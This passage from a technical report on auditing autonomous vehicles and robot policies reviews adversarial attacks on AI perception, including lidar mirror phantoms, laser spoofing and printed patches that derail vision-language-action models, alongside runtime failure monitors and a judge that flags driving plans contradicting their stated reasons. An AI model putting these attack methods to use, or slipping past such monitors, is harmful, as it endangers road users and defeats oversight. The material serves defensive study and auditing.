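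| A printed pattern | The image is accurate, but the network misreads it | The pattern is visible in the recording, and behaviour recovers when someone covers it |

The right fix depends on whether the error came from a spoofed sensor or a deceptive object. Retraining the network won't correct a false satellite position, and a better camera will still capture the pattern that misleads the network.

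### From a false reading to a crash

A false reading is dangerous only if it changes what the vehicle does. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, drones and ground robots. They mapped how each error would have to travel through the software to have a physical effect. For a phantom car in the lidar data, the route is roughly this:

1. The lidar detector reports a car on an empty road.
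2. *Sensor fusion*, which combines the reports of several sensors, accepts the car although the camera shows nothing there.
3. The tracking program sees the car in enough frames to treat it as a real object.
4. The prediction program estimates where the car will go.
5. The planner brakes hard if the phantom is close, or if its predicted path comes close.

The phantom can fail at any of these steps. For example, attackers have difficulty creating one within about five metres of a modern lidar, so it is hard to force an immediate emergency stop. Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider a moving phantom at medium range more feasible, because the prediction program may extend the phantom's path into the car's lane.

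Ordinary software design can also stop an error. One published attack caused a car to predict that a parked vehicle was about to move, which made the car brake. The attack would probably have had no effect on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, because Apollo doesn't predict a path for an object that is barely moving.

Later stages of the software can also make a small error worse. Using recorded city drives, Zhang, Luo and colleagues changed the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker discarded the car's history and started a new track, which was too short for the software to predict the car's path. An audit that checked only whether the software had detected an object would have found no fault. Much the same fault occurred without an attacker in the fatal Uber crash in Tempe.

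Researchers had tested only 4 of the survey's 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system with sensor fusion. Most published success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well an attack would work on a car with several sensors.

An auditor should count how often an attack affects each stage, from detection to braking. Suppose that in 100 test runs the lidar detector reports a phantom object 90 times, the fused object list contains it 20 times, and the car brakes hard 5 times. The audit should include both the detector's 90% failure rate and the vehicle's 5% rate, because an update to the fusion rules could raise the vehicle's rate without changing the detector's.

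The survey leaves out end-to-end systems such as Alpamayo. For these, the auditor has to compare the path with and without the false input, and use a probe to check whether the network encoded the phantom object.

### What mirrors did to a test car

A lidar calculates positions as if its light always travelled in a straight line. If a pulse goes 5 metres to a mirror and then 3 metres to a wall, the lidar reports an object 8 metres away in the direction of the mirror. If the mirror deflects the pulse onto the ground instead, the lidar may report open road and miss whatever stands behind the mirror.

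In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) produced both effects in a car park in clear, dry weather, with a lidar on the roof of a Kia Soul. With the car stationary, they tested whether a mirror could hide a 50 cm traffic cone four metres ahead. The cone disappeared from the lidar data in every configuration they tried, and Autoware, the open-source software that ran the car, marked the space as free.

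This test needs a carefully worded claim because the mirror is itself an obstacle, and a moving car would have hit it before reaching the cone. The auditor should therefore require the car to stop before any solid object in its path, rather than to detect the cone.

In the other test, a mirror created a phantom. Autoware labelled a sparse phantom "unknown" and denser ones "car", with 65% to 74% confidence. When Autoware drove the car at 8 km/h, the car stopped for the phantom, even in a configuration where the software had labelled the phantom "unknown". Yahia and colleagues don't state how many of these runs they made, so the study gives no failure rate. The detector used only lidar, so the result doesn't show what a car with sensor fusion would do.

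The study's rear-end collision happened only in simulation, where the car braked from over 25 km/h to a standstill in about a second and the car behind hit it. That outcome depends on the following car's distance and reactions as much as on the phantom obstacle. The physical tests are good evidence that a mirror can cause unnecessary braking, but they don't measure how often a crash would follow.

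### False positions and a check against inertial sensors

Many vehicles also use lidar to locate themselves, by aligning each scan with earlier scans or with a map. This usually works well near walls and corners, which give the software distinct shapes to align. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, showed that false lidar points can shift the estimated position even there. They recorded data indoors while a laser device spoofed a VLP-16 lidar, then ran three localisation programs on the recordings, 100 times each with different random seeds. Nearly every run had a position error of at least 3 metres. They cite errors of 0.29 metres on an ordinary road and 0.74 metres on a highway as enough for a car to leave its lane.

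The 100 runs reuse the same recordings, so they show that the programs fail consistently on those data, but not that the attack works nearly every time someone tries it. The programs processed recorded data without steering a vehicle, so the study doesn't measure how the attack affects a vehicle's path. Newer lidars that randomise their pulse timing would probably be harder to spoof.

Two of the three programs already combined lidar with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation and which a laser aimed at the lidar doesn't affect. The combined estimate failed anyway, presumably because the false points pulled it along with them. Nagata and colleagues therefore keep the two sources apart and compare them. *Dead reckoning* estimates the vehicle's movement from its inertial sensors and wheels, without looking at the surroundings. The check measures how far the lidar-based estimate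 disagrees with dead reckoning in direction and in speed, and adds the two:

$$D = w_{\text{ori}} E_{\text{orientation}} + w_{\text{speed}} E_{\text{speed}}$$

If $D$ exceeds a threshold, the software discards the lidar position and relies on dead reckoning until the attack ends. In simulation, on two courses not used to set the weights, 96% of detections were correct and the check caught 97% of what it should have. A much smaller share of alarms would be real on public roads, because attacks are rare there and the test courses contained several.

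A simpler version shows what such a check can and can't catch. Suppose the software compares two estimates of how far the car has moved sideways. Over one second, dead reckoning has a typical error of 0.10 metres and lidar one of 0.05 metres, so the difference between them has a typical error of

$$\sqrt{0.10^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.11 \text{ m}$$

If the errors in different seconds are independent, the typical error of the total difference after $n$ seconds is $0.11\sqrt{n}$ metres. The software raises an alarm when the total difference exceeds three times that.

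| False sideways drift | Alarm after | Position error by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 m per second | 1 s | 0.60 m |
| 0.20 m per second | 3 s | 0.60 m |
| 0.05 m per second | 45 s | 2.25 m |

Comparing ten times a second would catch the fastest drift after 0.4 seconds, when the error is 0.24 metres and the car is probably still in its lane. It would hardly help with the slowest drift, which looks like the normal errors of dead reckoning. The car needs an independent reference to catch that, such as the camera's view of the lane lines. An auditor should therefore test slow drifts as well as jumps.

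Slow drift is also the main concern with false satellite signals. Most vehicles combine satellite positions with data from other sensors, which limits the harm. But Zhang, Luo and colleagues cite an attack in which the false position dominated the combined estimate when the other sensors had less influence, and led the vehicle off the road.

A false position can affect a car's predictions about other road users as well as its steering. In another of their experiments, an error of less than a metre in the car's own position made the software predict that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car. An auditor who tests false positions should check these predictions too.

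### What the checks miss

Comparing sensors works best when the attack deceives only one of them. Yahia and colleagues suggest comparing lidar with cameras to catch mirrors, because the camera would still show the hidden cone and no phantom. That seems optimistic, because mirrors reflect visible light too. A camera mounted near the lidar may show a reflected car just where the lidar detects one, and a mirror in front of a cone hides it from both. They didn't test this comparison, so an auditor should run the mirror test with every sensor switched on.

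Sensors also disagree when no one is attacking them. Suppose a camera misses 1% of real cars at a certain distance by day and 30% at night. Software that discarded every lidar object the camera couldn't confirm would ignore 30% of real cars at that distance at night. Slowing down until the sensors agree is safer, but a phantom object can still slow the car.

Yahia and colleagues tried only one defence, a thermal camera. It showed the mirror as a cool rectangle against warm asphalt, and no heat where the lidar reported the phantom. They give no detection rates and note that thermal contrast falls on hot days. A parked car that has cooled may also match the temperature of its surroundings, so a lack of heat doesn't prove that an object is a phantom.

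Other checks test whether the data are physically plausible. A real object blocks the laser and leaves a shadow of missing points behind it, which a crude forgery may lack. A mirror phantom can pass this check because the mirror also blocks the view behind it. Yahia and colleagues also propose recognising mirrors by the strength and shape of the returning pulse, but they haven't built this. The method may not work well for phantoms, since the light also bounces off an ordinary surface before it returns.

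Checking that an object stays consistent over time helps against phantoms that flicker or jump, but the check takes time. A lidar that scans ten times a second needs 0.3 seconds to capture three extra frames, and a car at 50 km/h travels about four metres in that time. A child who runs out from behind a parked SUV appears as suddenly as a phantom does. Uber's one-second braking delay shows how dangerous it can be to wait.

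An attacker who knows about a check can try to satisfy it. Zhang, Luo and colleagues cite physical objects that fooled camera and lidar together, false lidar points that dominated the fused result, and attacks on newer lidars with built-in protection. Nagata and colleagues don't report testing their inertial check against an attacker who knows about it. A detection rate measured only against attackers who don't know about the check is probably too high. An auditor should therefore have someone with full knowledge of the check try to defeat it, and report that result separately.

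### Printed patterns and robot arms

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, placed a printed patch in view of a real robot arm running OpenVLA. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger from one bowl to another. They ran each task 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it.

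Chance can't explain drops that large, but the study had no control with a harmless print of the same size, and any unfamiliar object might have caused some of the failures. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) included such a control, in simulation. A patch of random noise raised OpenVLA's average failure rate from 25% to 47%, while patches designed to mislead the network raised it to between 97% and 100%. If a harmless print had lowered the real arm's success rate by a similar number of percentage points, the design of the patch would still account for more than half of the drop in each task.

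Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, got a similar result with a small patterned ball. On a real two-armed robot, the average success rate over five tasks fell from 60.2% to 28.4% for π0 and from 43.2% to 17.6% for RDT, another robot model. They didn't test a plain ball for comparison or state how many attempts the real robot made. They also describe success as dropping by 81% to 82%, but those figures are the share of the simulated effect that carried over to the real robot.

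More cameras seem to make a robot harder to deceive. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, the ball reduced success by 31 to 40 percentage points when all three cameras could see it, and by 14 to 19 when only one could. Xu and colleagues found that two models with a wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT and π0, failed in 65% and 46% of attempts under an attack that made OpenVLA fail every time. The three models differ in other ways, so the extra camera may not fully explain the lower failure rates.

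Simple image processing barely helps. When Wang and colleagues compressed or blurred the simulated images before OpenVLA received them, the failure rate under attack fell only from 81% to about 80%. Robust training did better. Xu and colleagues trained OpenVLA's visual encoder to give the same output whether or not an image contained a patch. The table shows average failure rates over four sets of simulated tasks.

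| Patch | Original encoder | After robust training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 27% |
| Random noise | 47% | 27% |
| Xu and colleagues' own | 100% | 66% |
| Earlier design aimed at movement size | 97% | 78% |
| Earlier design aimed at movement direction | 97% | 61% |

After this training, random noise made almost no difference, but the robot still failed most of the time on average when the patch was designed to mislead it. Failure rates varied widely by task. Under Xu and colleagues' own patch, the retrained model failed in 39% of attempts on one set of tasks and 91% on the long ones. It is unclear from the paper whether they designed new patches against the retrained encoder. If they reused the old ones, an attacker with access to the new encoder could probably cause more failures than the table shows.

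Keeping a fine-tuned model secret is not enough protection either. Patches made with only the original, public version of OpenVLA caused its fine-tuned copies to fail in 75% of attempts. The patches had much less effect on π0, raising its failure rate by about nine percentage points.

A robot can also compare its camera images with its joint readings. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) uses this comparison to detect adversarial patches and then intervene. Under one attack, the defence raised OpenVLA's success rate from 0% to 64% on LIBERO's spatial tasks and from 7% to 42% on its long tasks.

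Xu and colleagues suggest a reason why joint readings would be informative. Their patches tended to look like pieces of a robot arm, and they suspect that the network has become too sensitive to the arm's appearance because the arm is in nearly every training image. The evidence is mostly visual, so this remains a guess. If they're right, a patch that misleads the network about the cup but not about the arm might pass the joint check, and an auditor should test for that.

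### What interpretability adds

Heat maps sometimes reveal a patch. When Xu and colleagues put their patch in the corner of the image, OpenVLA's attention concentrated on that corner in the first and last layers. But Wang and colleagues found that attention often moved to the background or to an area beside the patch. A bright spot on a wall is therefore worth investigating, but a normal-looking map doesn't show that a patch is harmless, because an attacker who can redirect the network's attention can also change the map.

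Covering the suspect area and rerunning the policy is a better test. If the robot's movement returns to normal, the pattern was probably responsible. As in any masking test, the result can depend on what the auditor covers the area with. *RECLAIM* (2026) similarly notes that knowing the policy is sensitive to a region doesn't establish which way of repairing that region is best. Its method uses the policy's attention to judge the candidate repairs.

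An auditor with access to the weights can also intervene inside the network. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) describes a defence that changes the model's internal signals at run time without altering the image or the weights. The same kind of intervention can serve as a test. If suppressing a few activations restores the correct movement, the patch probably caused the error through them. The auditor should then check that the robot still reacts to real but unfamiliar objects, since a defence that suppresses strange patterns might also make the robot ignore a child's brightly printed toy.

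These methods help with patches because they can locate the network's mistake. With a mirror phantom, the network may be working correctly. A probe would find a car in its activations, deleting the phantom's points would release the brakes, and activation patching would trace the braking back to those points. These results would describe the network accurately, but they wouldn't show that the road was empty.

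A perfect forgery would produce the same activations, heat maps and probe readings as a real car, just as the full and empty mugs look alike to a camera. Most forgeries aren't that good, so a classifier trained on activations might detect a flaw, such as a phantom having too few points, but a better forgery might not have that flaw.

The missing evidence has to come from another source, such as a second sensor, an earlier frame, a map or a witness. An auditor who investigates a sudden stop should check the sensor signal before the neural network. If the log contains a car 8 metres ahead and the camera recording shows an empty road, the detector may have made a mistake, or the lidar may have received light that really did travel that far. To tell which happened, the auditor needs the raw lidar data, which is available only if the company kept it.

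## Checking perception while the machine is running

No audit before release can cover every scene a machine will meet. A *runtime monitor* is a check that runs alongside the policy and can raise an alarm or trigger a stop. It has far less time to run than the tests described so far. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Alpamayo 1.5 makes a new plan ten times a second, so a check on every plan has to finish within 100 milliseconds.

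Most monitors compute a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Researchers often evaluate the score by its *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen failed attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every failed attempt scores higher than every successful one.

### Unfamiliar input

Some monitors measure how far the current input lies from the training data. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, do this with the activations $h$ just before the policy's output layer:

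$$D^2 = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation over the training data and $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary around it. Suppose $h$ has two unrelated numbers, which typically vary by 1 and by 0.1. A deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the score in the first number but 25 in the second. The method needs only the policy's training demonstrations. It adds at most one pass through the action expert, and that pass can run while the policy generates its movement.

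Unfamiliar input is an imperfect predictor of failure. A new tablecloth is usually harmless, and a robot can still drop a cup at a familiar table. The prediction is least reliable on new tasks. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors on 600 simulated attempts by the robot policy π0.5. The image-novelty score from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) had an AUROC of 0.87 on tasks it had trained on and 0.66 on others.

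Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, found a similar drop with OpenVLA. They report *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of failures a monitor catches and the share of successes it does not flag. The distance score above reached 67% on familiar tasks and 51% on new ones, even though the researchers had also given it failed attempts for comparison.

### Disagreement among sampled actions

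π0.5 starts each movement from random noise, so it can produce several different movements for the same image. If they scatter widely, the policy may have no reliable response to the scene. This signal needs no training, only some successful attempts for setting the threshold.

But the extra samples take time. According to *SAFE* (2025), which introduced a failure detector, generating ten movements instead of one made π0 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower. A slower policy acts on older images, which can itself cause failures.

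Results vary a lot. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' comparison, the spread of sampled actions had an AUROC of 0.79 on familiar tasks and 0.84 on new ones. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which cut OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17%. The variation in its actions when they shifted the image slightly had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than guessing.

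Checking for disagreement between samples also misses consistent mistakes. The policy that dropped the soup where the basket used to be would probably have made nearly the same movement in every sample. The check can also raise a false alarm when there are two good routes around an obstacle, because some samples take one route and some take the other.

Seligmann and colleagues avoid the extra samples by comparing consecutive plans. A policy might plan $H$ moves, carry out the first $R$ and then plan again, so the rest of the old plan overlaps with the new one. The mismatch is

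$$m = \frac{1}{H-R}\sum_{i=1}^{H-R} \frac{\left|a^{\text{old}}_{R+i} - a^{\text{new}}_{i}\right|}{v}$$

where $v$ is the range of movement in the new plan, so a one-centimetre mismatch counts for more during slow, precise work. They smooth the score heavily because robots sometimes have good reason to change plans. With their setting, it takes seven new plans for the score to register half of a lasting mismatch.

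On a real robot running π0.5, this check did better than the distance score on a task with blocks and slightly worse on one with a drawer. Seligmann and colleagues therefore raise an alarm if either score is too high. This catches more kinds of failure but also causes more false alarms. If two monitors each raise false alarms in 5% of successful attempts, the combined rate could be nearly 10%.

### Failure probes

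A failure probe estimates from the policy's activations whether the attempt will fail. The detector in *SAFE* learns from successful and failed attempts at many tasks. One version uses a small network $g$ to compute a risk between 0 and 1 at each step, and adds up the results:

$$s_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(h_k)\big)$$

It adds less than a millisecond. Its AUROC on new tasks, averaged over four combinations of policy and simulator, was 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best method that detects unfamiliar inputs. Its main drawback is the data it needs. For the real-robot test, the researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, and deliberately collecting failures would be unacceptable for many machines.

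*SAFE* also labels every moment of a failed attempt as a failure, even those before anything went wrong. Park and colleagues instead train their probe so that its highest score in a failed attempt exceeds its highest score in a successful one. A second training rule pushes scores up after the sharpest rise and down before it. On new tasks with OpenVLA, the probe's balanced accuracy was 83%, compared with 78% for *SAFE*'s detector. The probe took about a millisecond per step, while a separate vision-language model that was given the video took 2.3 seconds and was less accurate.

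Bhardwaj and colleagues need no failed attempts at all. Their probe estimates the share of the task that remains, $\hat\zeta_t$, and the monitor compares it with the share that should remain by that time:

$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\bar T}\right)$$

Here $\bar T$ is the average length of a successful demonstration. If a task normally takes 20 seconds and the probe reads 0.8 after 10 seconds, the score is 0.3, which means the robot is well behind schedule. The table shows their results for whole attempts by π0.5.

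| Monitor | Needs failed attempts | Delay | AUROC, all tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images | No | 0.25 ms | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Unfamiliar activations | No | 0.17 ms | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Spread of sampled actions | No | 1.1 ms | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| *SAFE* probe | Yes | 0.12 ms | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Progress probe | No | 0.03 ms | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Separate vision-language model, fine-tuned | Yes | 550 ms | 0.92 | Not tested |

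The delay for sampled actions probably leaves out the time needed to generate them.

Both probes may succeed partly because their scores track elapsed time. The progress score keeps rising after $\bar T$ even if the probe's reading never changes, and *SAFE*'s running total can only go up. Failed attempts often last until the time limit, so a timer alone might separate many of them from successes. Bhardwaj and colleagues' comparison doesn't include a timer, and an auditor should add one.

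Other evidence suggests that activations contain more than timing information. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, found that probes on OpenVLA and π0.5 predicted outcomes substantially better than baselines that used progress, remaining time, the task's identity or the robot's joint readings. Features from two general image networks also predicted outcomes, so some of the signal may be visible in the image. A monitor can still use that signal, but a probe that predicts failure well is little evidence of what the policy itself perceived.

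In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, a study from an ICML 2026 workshop, Yang and Mokalla compared signals of failure inside π0.5. They trained probes to read the robot's direction of movement and gripper state from the action expert. The direction probe's confidence was the strongest sign of failure. Attention patterns also helped to predict failure, and the gripper probes were weaker. A control with random labels indicated that the direction probe's confidence was informative only when the probe had learned real directions. One plausible explanation is that the activations no longer clearly favour one movement when an attempt is failing. The signals summarised whole episodes, so the ranking doesn't establish how early a monitor could warn of failure.

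The other probes also catch many failures late. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests, with false alarms limited to 5%, *SAFE*'s detector caught only 8% of failures by the halfway point of the attempt and 77% by the end. A version with a memory of earlier steps caught 37% by halfway and 72% by the end. The progress probe caught 19% by halfway and 64% by the end.

Results for single tasks on a real robot are less certain. The progress probe had an AUROC of 0.26 at identifying failed moments while the robot poured coffee beans, which is much worse than guessing. When the researchers left that task out of the probe's training, its AUROC was 0.84. Neither number is very reliable, because there were only 20 attempts per task.

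### Comparing the stated reason with the path

When a driving model writes a reason for its path, the monitor can also check whether the two agree. A contradiction is suspicious even if the reason doesn't reflect how the model actually chose the path. *Drive the Thoughts* describes a monitor that gives the reason and the path to a language model acting as a judge. The judge needs only a prompt with a few examples, with no training on failures.

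Early versions often mistook a bend in the road for a change of lane. In one scene, the model wrote that it would nudge left, but its path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. But the road curved right, and the car had moved left relative to the lane. Adding the car's distance from the lane centre, which requires a detailed map, improved the results with all four judges. The table shows these results for 100 plans by Alpamayo 1.5, 26 of which people had labelled as contradicting their reasons.

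| Judge | Contradictions caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, without lane data | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | Not measured |

Jev is fast because it outputs probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. At 50 km/h, a car travels 52 metres while DeepSeek checks one plan. Qwen returns its answer long after the car has finished the 6.4-second path.

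A plan that contradicts its stated reasons isn't necessarily dangerous. Nine of the 100 plans were unsafe, and the monitor with Opus flagged seven of them, along with 18 safe ones. The other two unsafe plans matched their stated reasons, so even a perfect consistency check would have missed them. A monitor that checked only for unfamiliar camera images caught at most three of the nine.

These figures are probably optimistic, because people had first removed every plan with an unreliable reason, which nobody would do in a moving car. They removed a third of the original 150 plans, mostly because the text described something that wasn't there.

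### Setting the threshold

Most of the robot monitors above set their thresholds by *conformal calibration*. Suppose a developer records 19 successful attempts, notes the highest score in each, and sets the threshold at the highest of those 19 scores. If a new successful attempt comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to 20th among the 20 scores. The chance that it exceeds the threshold and causes a false alarm is therefore at most 1 in 20, or 5%.

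With $n$ successful attempts and a tolerated false alarm rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th lowest score, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

A rate of 1% requires at least 99 successful attempts, and 0.1% requires 999. Scores often change in a regular way during a task, so *SAFE*, *FailureSpot* (2026), and Park and colleagues use a threshold that varies with time. Seligmann and colleagues use a constant threshold because some of their real tasks vary too much in length.

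The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that produced random numbers would satisfy it and be useless at catching failures. The guaranteed rate is also an average, so a 5% rate over ten tasks could mean no false alarms on nine of them and 50% on the tenth.

The argument holds only if the new attempt is interchangeable with the recorded ones. Suppose the highest score in each successful daytime attempt follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10. A threshold of 0.46 then causes false alarms in about 5% of successful attempts. If dim light raises the mean to 0.40 without making the robot fail more often, that rate rises to about 27%. A change that lowers the scores reduces false alarms, but the monitor may miss more failures.

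*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested *SAFE*'s detector under changes such as clutter, new objects and different lighting. On a real robot arm running π0, the detector's average F1 score was 0.41. The F1 score combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are right. Raising an alarm on every attempt would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the attempts failed.

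Rajaprakash and colleagues address this by rerunning the policy with added objects and reworded instructions, then using those attempts in training and calibration. This raised the score to 0.54 for π0, and from 0.75 to 0.81 for π0-FAST. They acknowledge that it doesn't restore the formal guarantee, since the robot may still meet a change that nobody included. A software update can also shift the scores, so an auditor should ask for a new calibration with each release and at each new type of site.

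### How many alarms are right

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of failures and raises false alarms in 1% of successful attempts. If $f$ is the share of attempts that fail, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{0.95f}{0.95f + 0.01(1-f)}$$

If 2% of 10,000 attempts fail, the monitor catches 190 of the 200 failures and raises 98 false alarms, so about 66% of its alarms are correct. If only 0.1% fail, it catches 9.5 failures on average and raises about 100 false alarms, so about 9% are correct. An operator in the second case may soon start to ignore the monitor, even though its detection and false-alarm rates are the same in both cases.

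The monitors above are less accurate than this. At the 77% detection and 5% false alarm rates measured for *SAFE*'s detector, 24% of alarms would be right if 2% of attempts failed, and 1.5% of alarms would be right if 0.1% of attempts failed. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' test set, where half of the attempts failed, 94% would be right. An auditor should therefore recalculate the share of alarms that are right for the failure rate expected in use. Because this share depends on the failure rate, a threshold with 5% false alarms doesn't make an alarm 95% likely to be right, although *SAFE* describes an alarm as having a "nominal confidence" of 95%.

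It also matters whether the false alarm rate applies to attempts or to single steps. A car that plans ten times a second makes 36,000 plans an hour, so a 1% rate per plan would mean 360 false alarms an hour. Mahato and Ren's best probe had an AUROC of 0.97 for steps shortly before a failure. They set its threshold above 95% of the scores from steps in normal operation, but it still raised an average of 3.3 separate warnings per episode with unaltered images.

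In *Drive the Thoughts*, waiting for two consecutive flags from the Qwen judge raised the share of correct alarms from 58% to 88% but lowered the share of contradictions caught from 88% to 60%.

### Responding to an alarm

The right response depends on how often alarms are right and on what a mistake costs. Let $p$ be the chance that an alarm is right, $L$ the harm that the response would prevent, and $C$ the cost of responding to a false alarm. Responding is worthwhile if

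$$pL > (1-p)C$$

With $p$ at 66%, this holds if the harm is more than about half the loss from a false alarm. With $p$ at 9%, the harm has to be more than ten times that loss. A monitor with many false alarms can therefore still justify a mild response, such as slowing slightly, when it couldn't justify an emergency stop.

| Response | Works best when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Alarms are often false and more information is coming | The machine may still reach the hazard |
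| Stop | Standing still is safe | Traffic behind, or a load in an unsafe position |
| Ask a person | The machine can wait safely for an answer | The answer comes too late or is wrong |
| Switch to a simpler controller | The network is at fault but other sensors work | The controller may depend on the same bad data |

Stopping is the obvious choice for a robot arm with an empty gripper and nobody nearby, but it can be dangerous for a car on a motorway. Braking from 108 km/h at a moderate 3 m/s² takes ten seconds and 150 metres, and leaves the car standing in a fast lane. Braking harder shortens the distance but gives the driver behind less time to react. Level crossings and tunnels are also bad places to stop, so the car may need to continue slowly to somewhere safer. A two-legged robot can fall over if its motors lose power, and an arm that freezes while pressing on someone may keep pressing.

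A person can help only if there is time, so the car should already be stopped or moving slowly in a safe place before it sends a question to a remote worker. The worker's answer can also be wrong, as the Austin school bus case shows. If the backup is a simpler controller, the auditor should check which sensors it uses. Emergency braking based on radar could still work when glare blinds the cameras, but a backup planner that uses the same object list as the main planner would miss any pedestrian missing from that list.

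One monitor can trigger different responses at different thresholds. In *Drive the Thoughts*, 77% to 88% of alarms were right at a strict threshold, depending on the judge, but the monitor caught only 27% to 42% of contradictions. That setting might suit switching to a backup controller. At a loose threshold, the monitor caught at least 88% of contradictions, but fewer than half of its alarms were right. That is good enough for saving plans for later review.

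The researchers tested this monitor on recorded plans, so the results don't show that acting on its alarms would make driving safer. An auditor needs to test the monitor together with the machine's response to its alarms, by introducing a fault and checking whether the machine reaches a safe state in time. The auditor should also trigger false alarms, especially where stopping is risky, because most alarms in normal operation may be false.

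## What regulators and standards ask for

A company that has tested its car's perception and runtime monitors still has to convince an authority that the car is safe enough to use. Europe, Japan and many other places require *type approval*, in which an authority examines a vehicle's design before anyone can sell the vehicle. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator acts if it later finds a defect. Both kinds of authority mostly ask for safe driving, records and evidence of careful engineering. Vehicle rules don't yet seem to clearly require companies to explain how a neural network perceives a scene.

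| Regime | What binds | Guidance or pending | Explanation of perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | The regulation, from about 30 January 2027 | Interpretation document | No specific duty so far |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | National laws that adopt it | Interpretation document | No specific duty so far |
| EU vehicles | Type-approval rules | AI Act requirements, through future vehicle rules | System description, not reasons for decisions |
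| EU machinery | Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | AI-related additions | Capabilities, limits and decision records |
| Britain | Automated Vehicles Act, in stages | Safety principles | No general duty |
| China | Data recorder standard | National rule on automated driving | No general duty known |
| United States | Defect law and crash reporting | Voluntary guidance | No general duty |

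### The UN rules

The UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. It needed two because countries belong to different treaties. Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 agreement that also suits countries without type approval, such as the United States.

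Manufacturers must run an audited *safety management system*, which covers how they find and handle risks throughout the driving system's life. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, they must also show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. After release, they must monitor the cars and report on their performance, and every car needs a data recorder. Manufacturers bring the evidence together in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

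The rules contain few fixed tests. Japan's delegate told WP.29 in March that the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a note from the law firm Sidley, also contrasts this approach with a single performance metric. The manufacturer therefore has to propose and defend a limit on, for example, how many stopped school buses a car may pass, and an auditor shouldn't expect to find that figure in the regulation.

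The general standard is a competent and careful human driver. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks UN vehicle rules, leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply this standard. Authorities may disagree about whether an explanation is good enough. They may also check different things because some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision, as Britain pointed out in September.

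Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and the draft counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. It then takes effect immediately, except in countries that object or choose not to apply it yet. UN News reported in June that the new framework would enter into force in about a month, but the treaty notice is more authoritative on Regulation 185.

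GTR 26 has no single starting date for manufacturers. After WP.29 votes to establish the regulation, each member country should start bringing some or all of it into national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country that can't do so must tell WP.29 why.

UNECE's draft interpretation document (2026) helps manufacturers and authorities apply both sets of rules. It adds explanations and examples but no new obligations. The working group planned to submit it to WP.29 in November for adoption in March 2027.

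### What the data recorder keeps

Many ordinary cars already have a crash recorder, but the EU rule for these devices excludes the location, date and time of an event. UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* specifies a recorder for automated driving that stores more context, including time-stamped events such as the driving system switching on or leaving its permitted operating conditions. During a triggering event such as a collision, this recorder also stores a series of data about the vehicle's motion and sensors.

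Images are probably the most useful recorded data for a perception audit. A correction to the draft of Regulation 185, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), made images mandatory from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. UNECE proposed the same interval for GTR 26. It then amended the recording specifications in Regulation 185 again before the June vote, according to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced*. Recorder designers should therefore take the interval from the adopted text, not the April draft.

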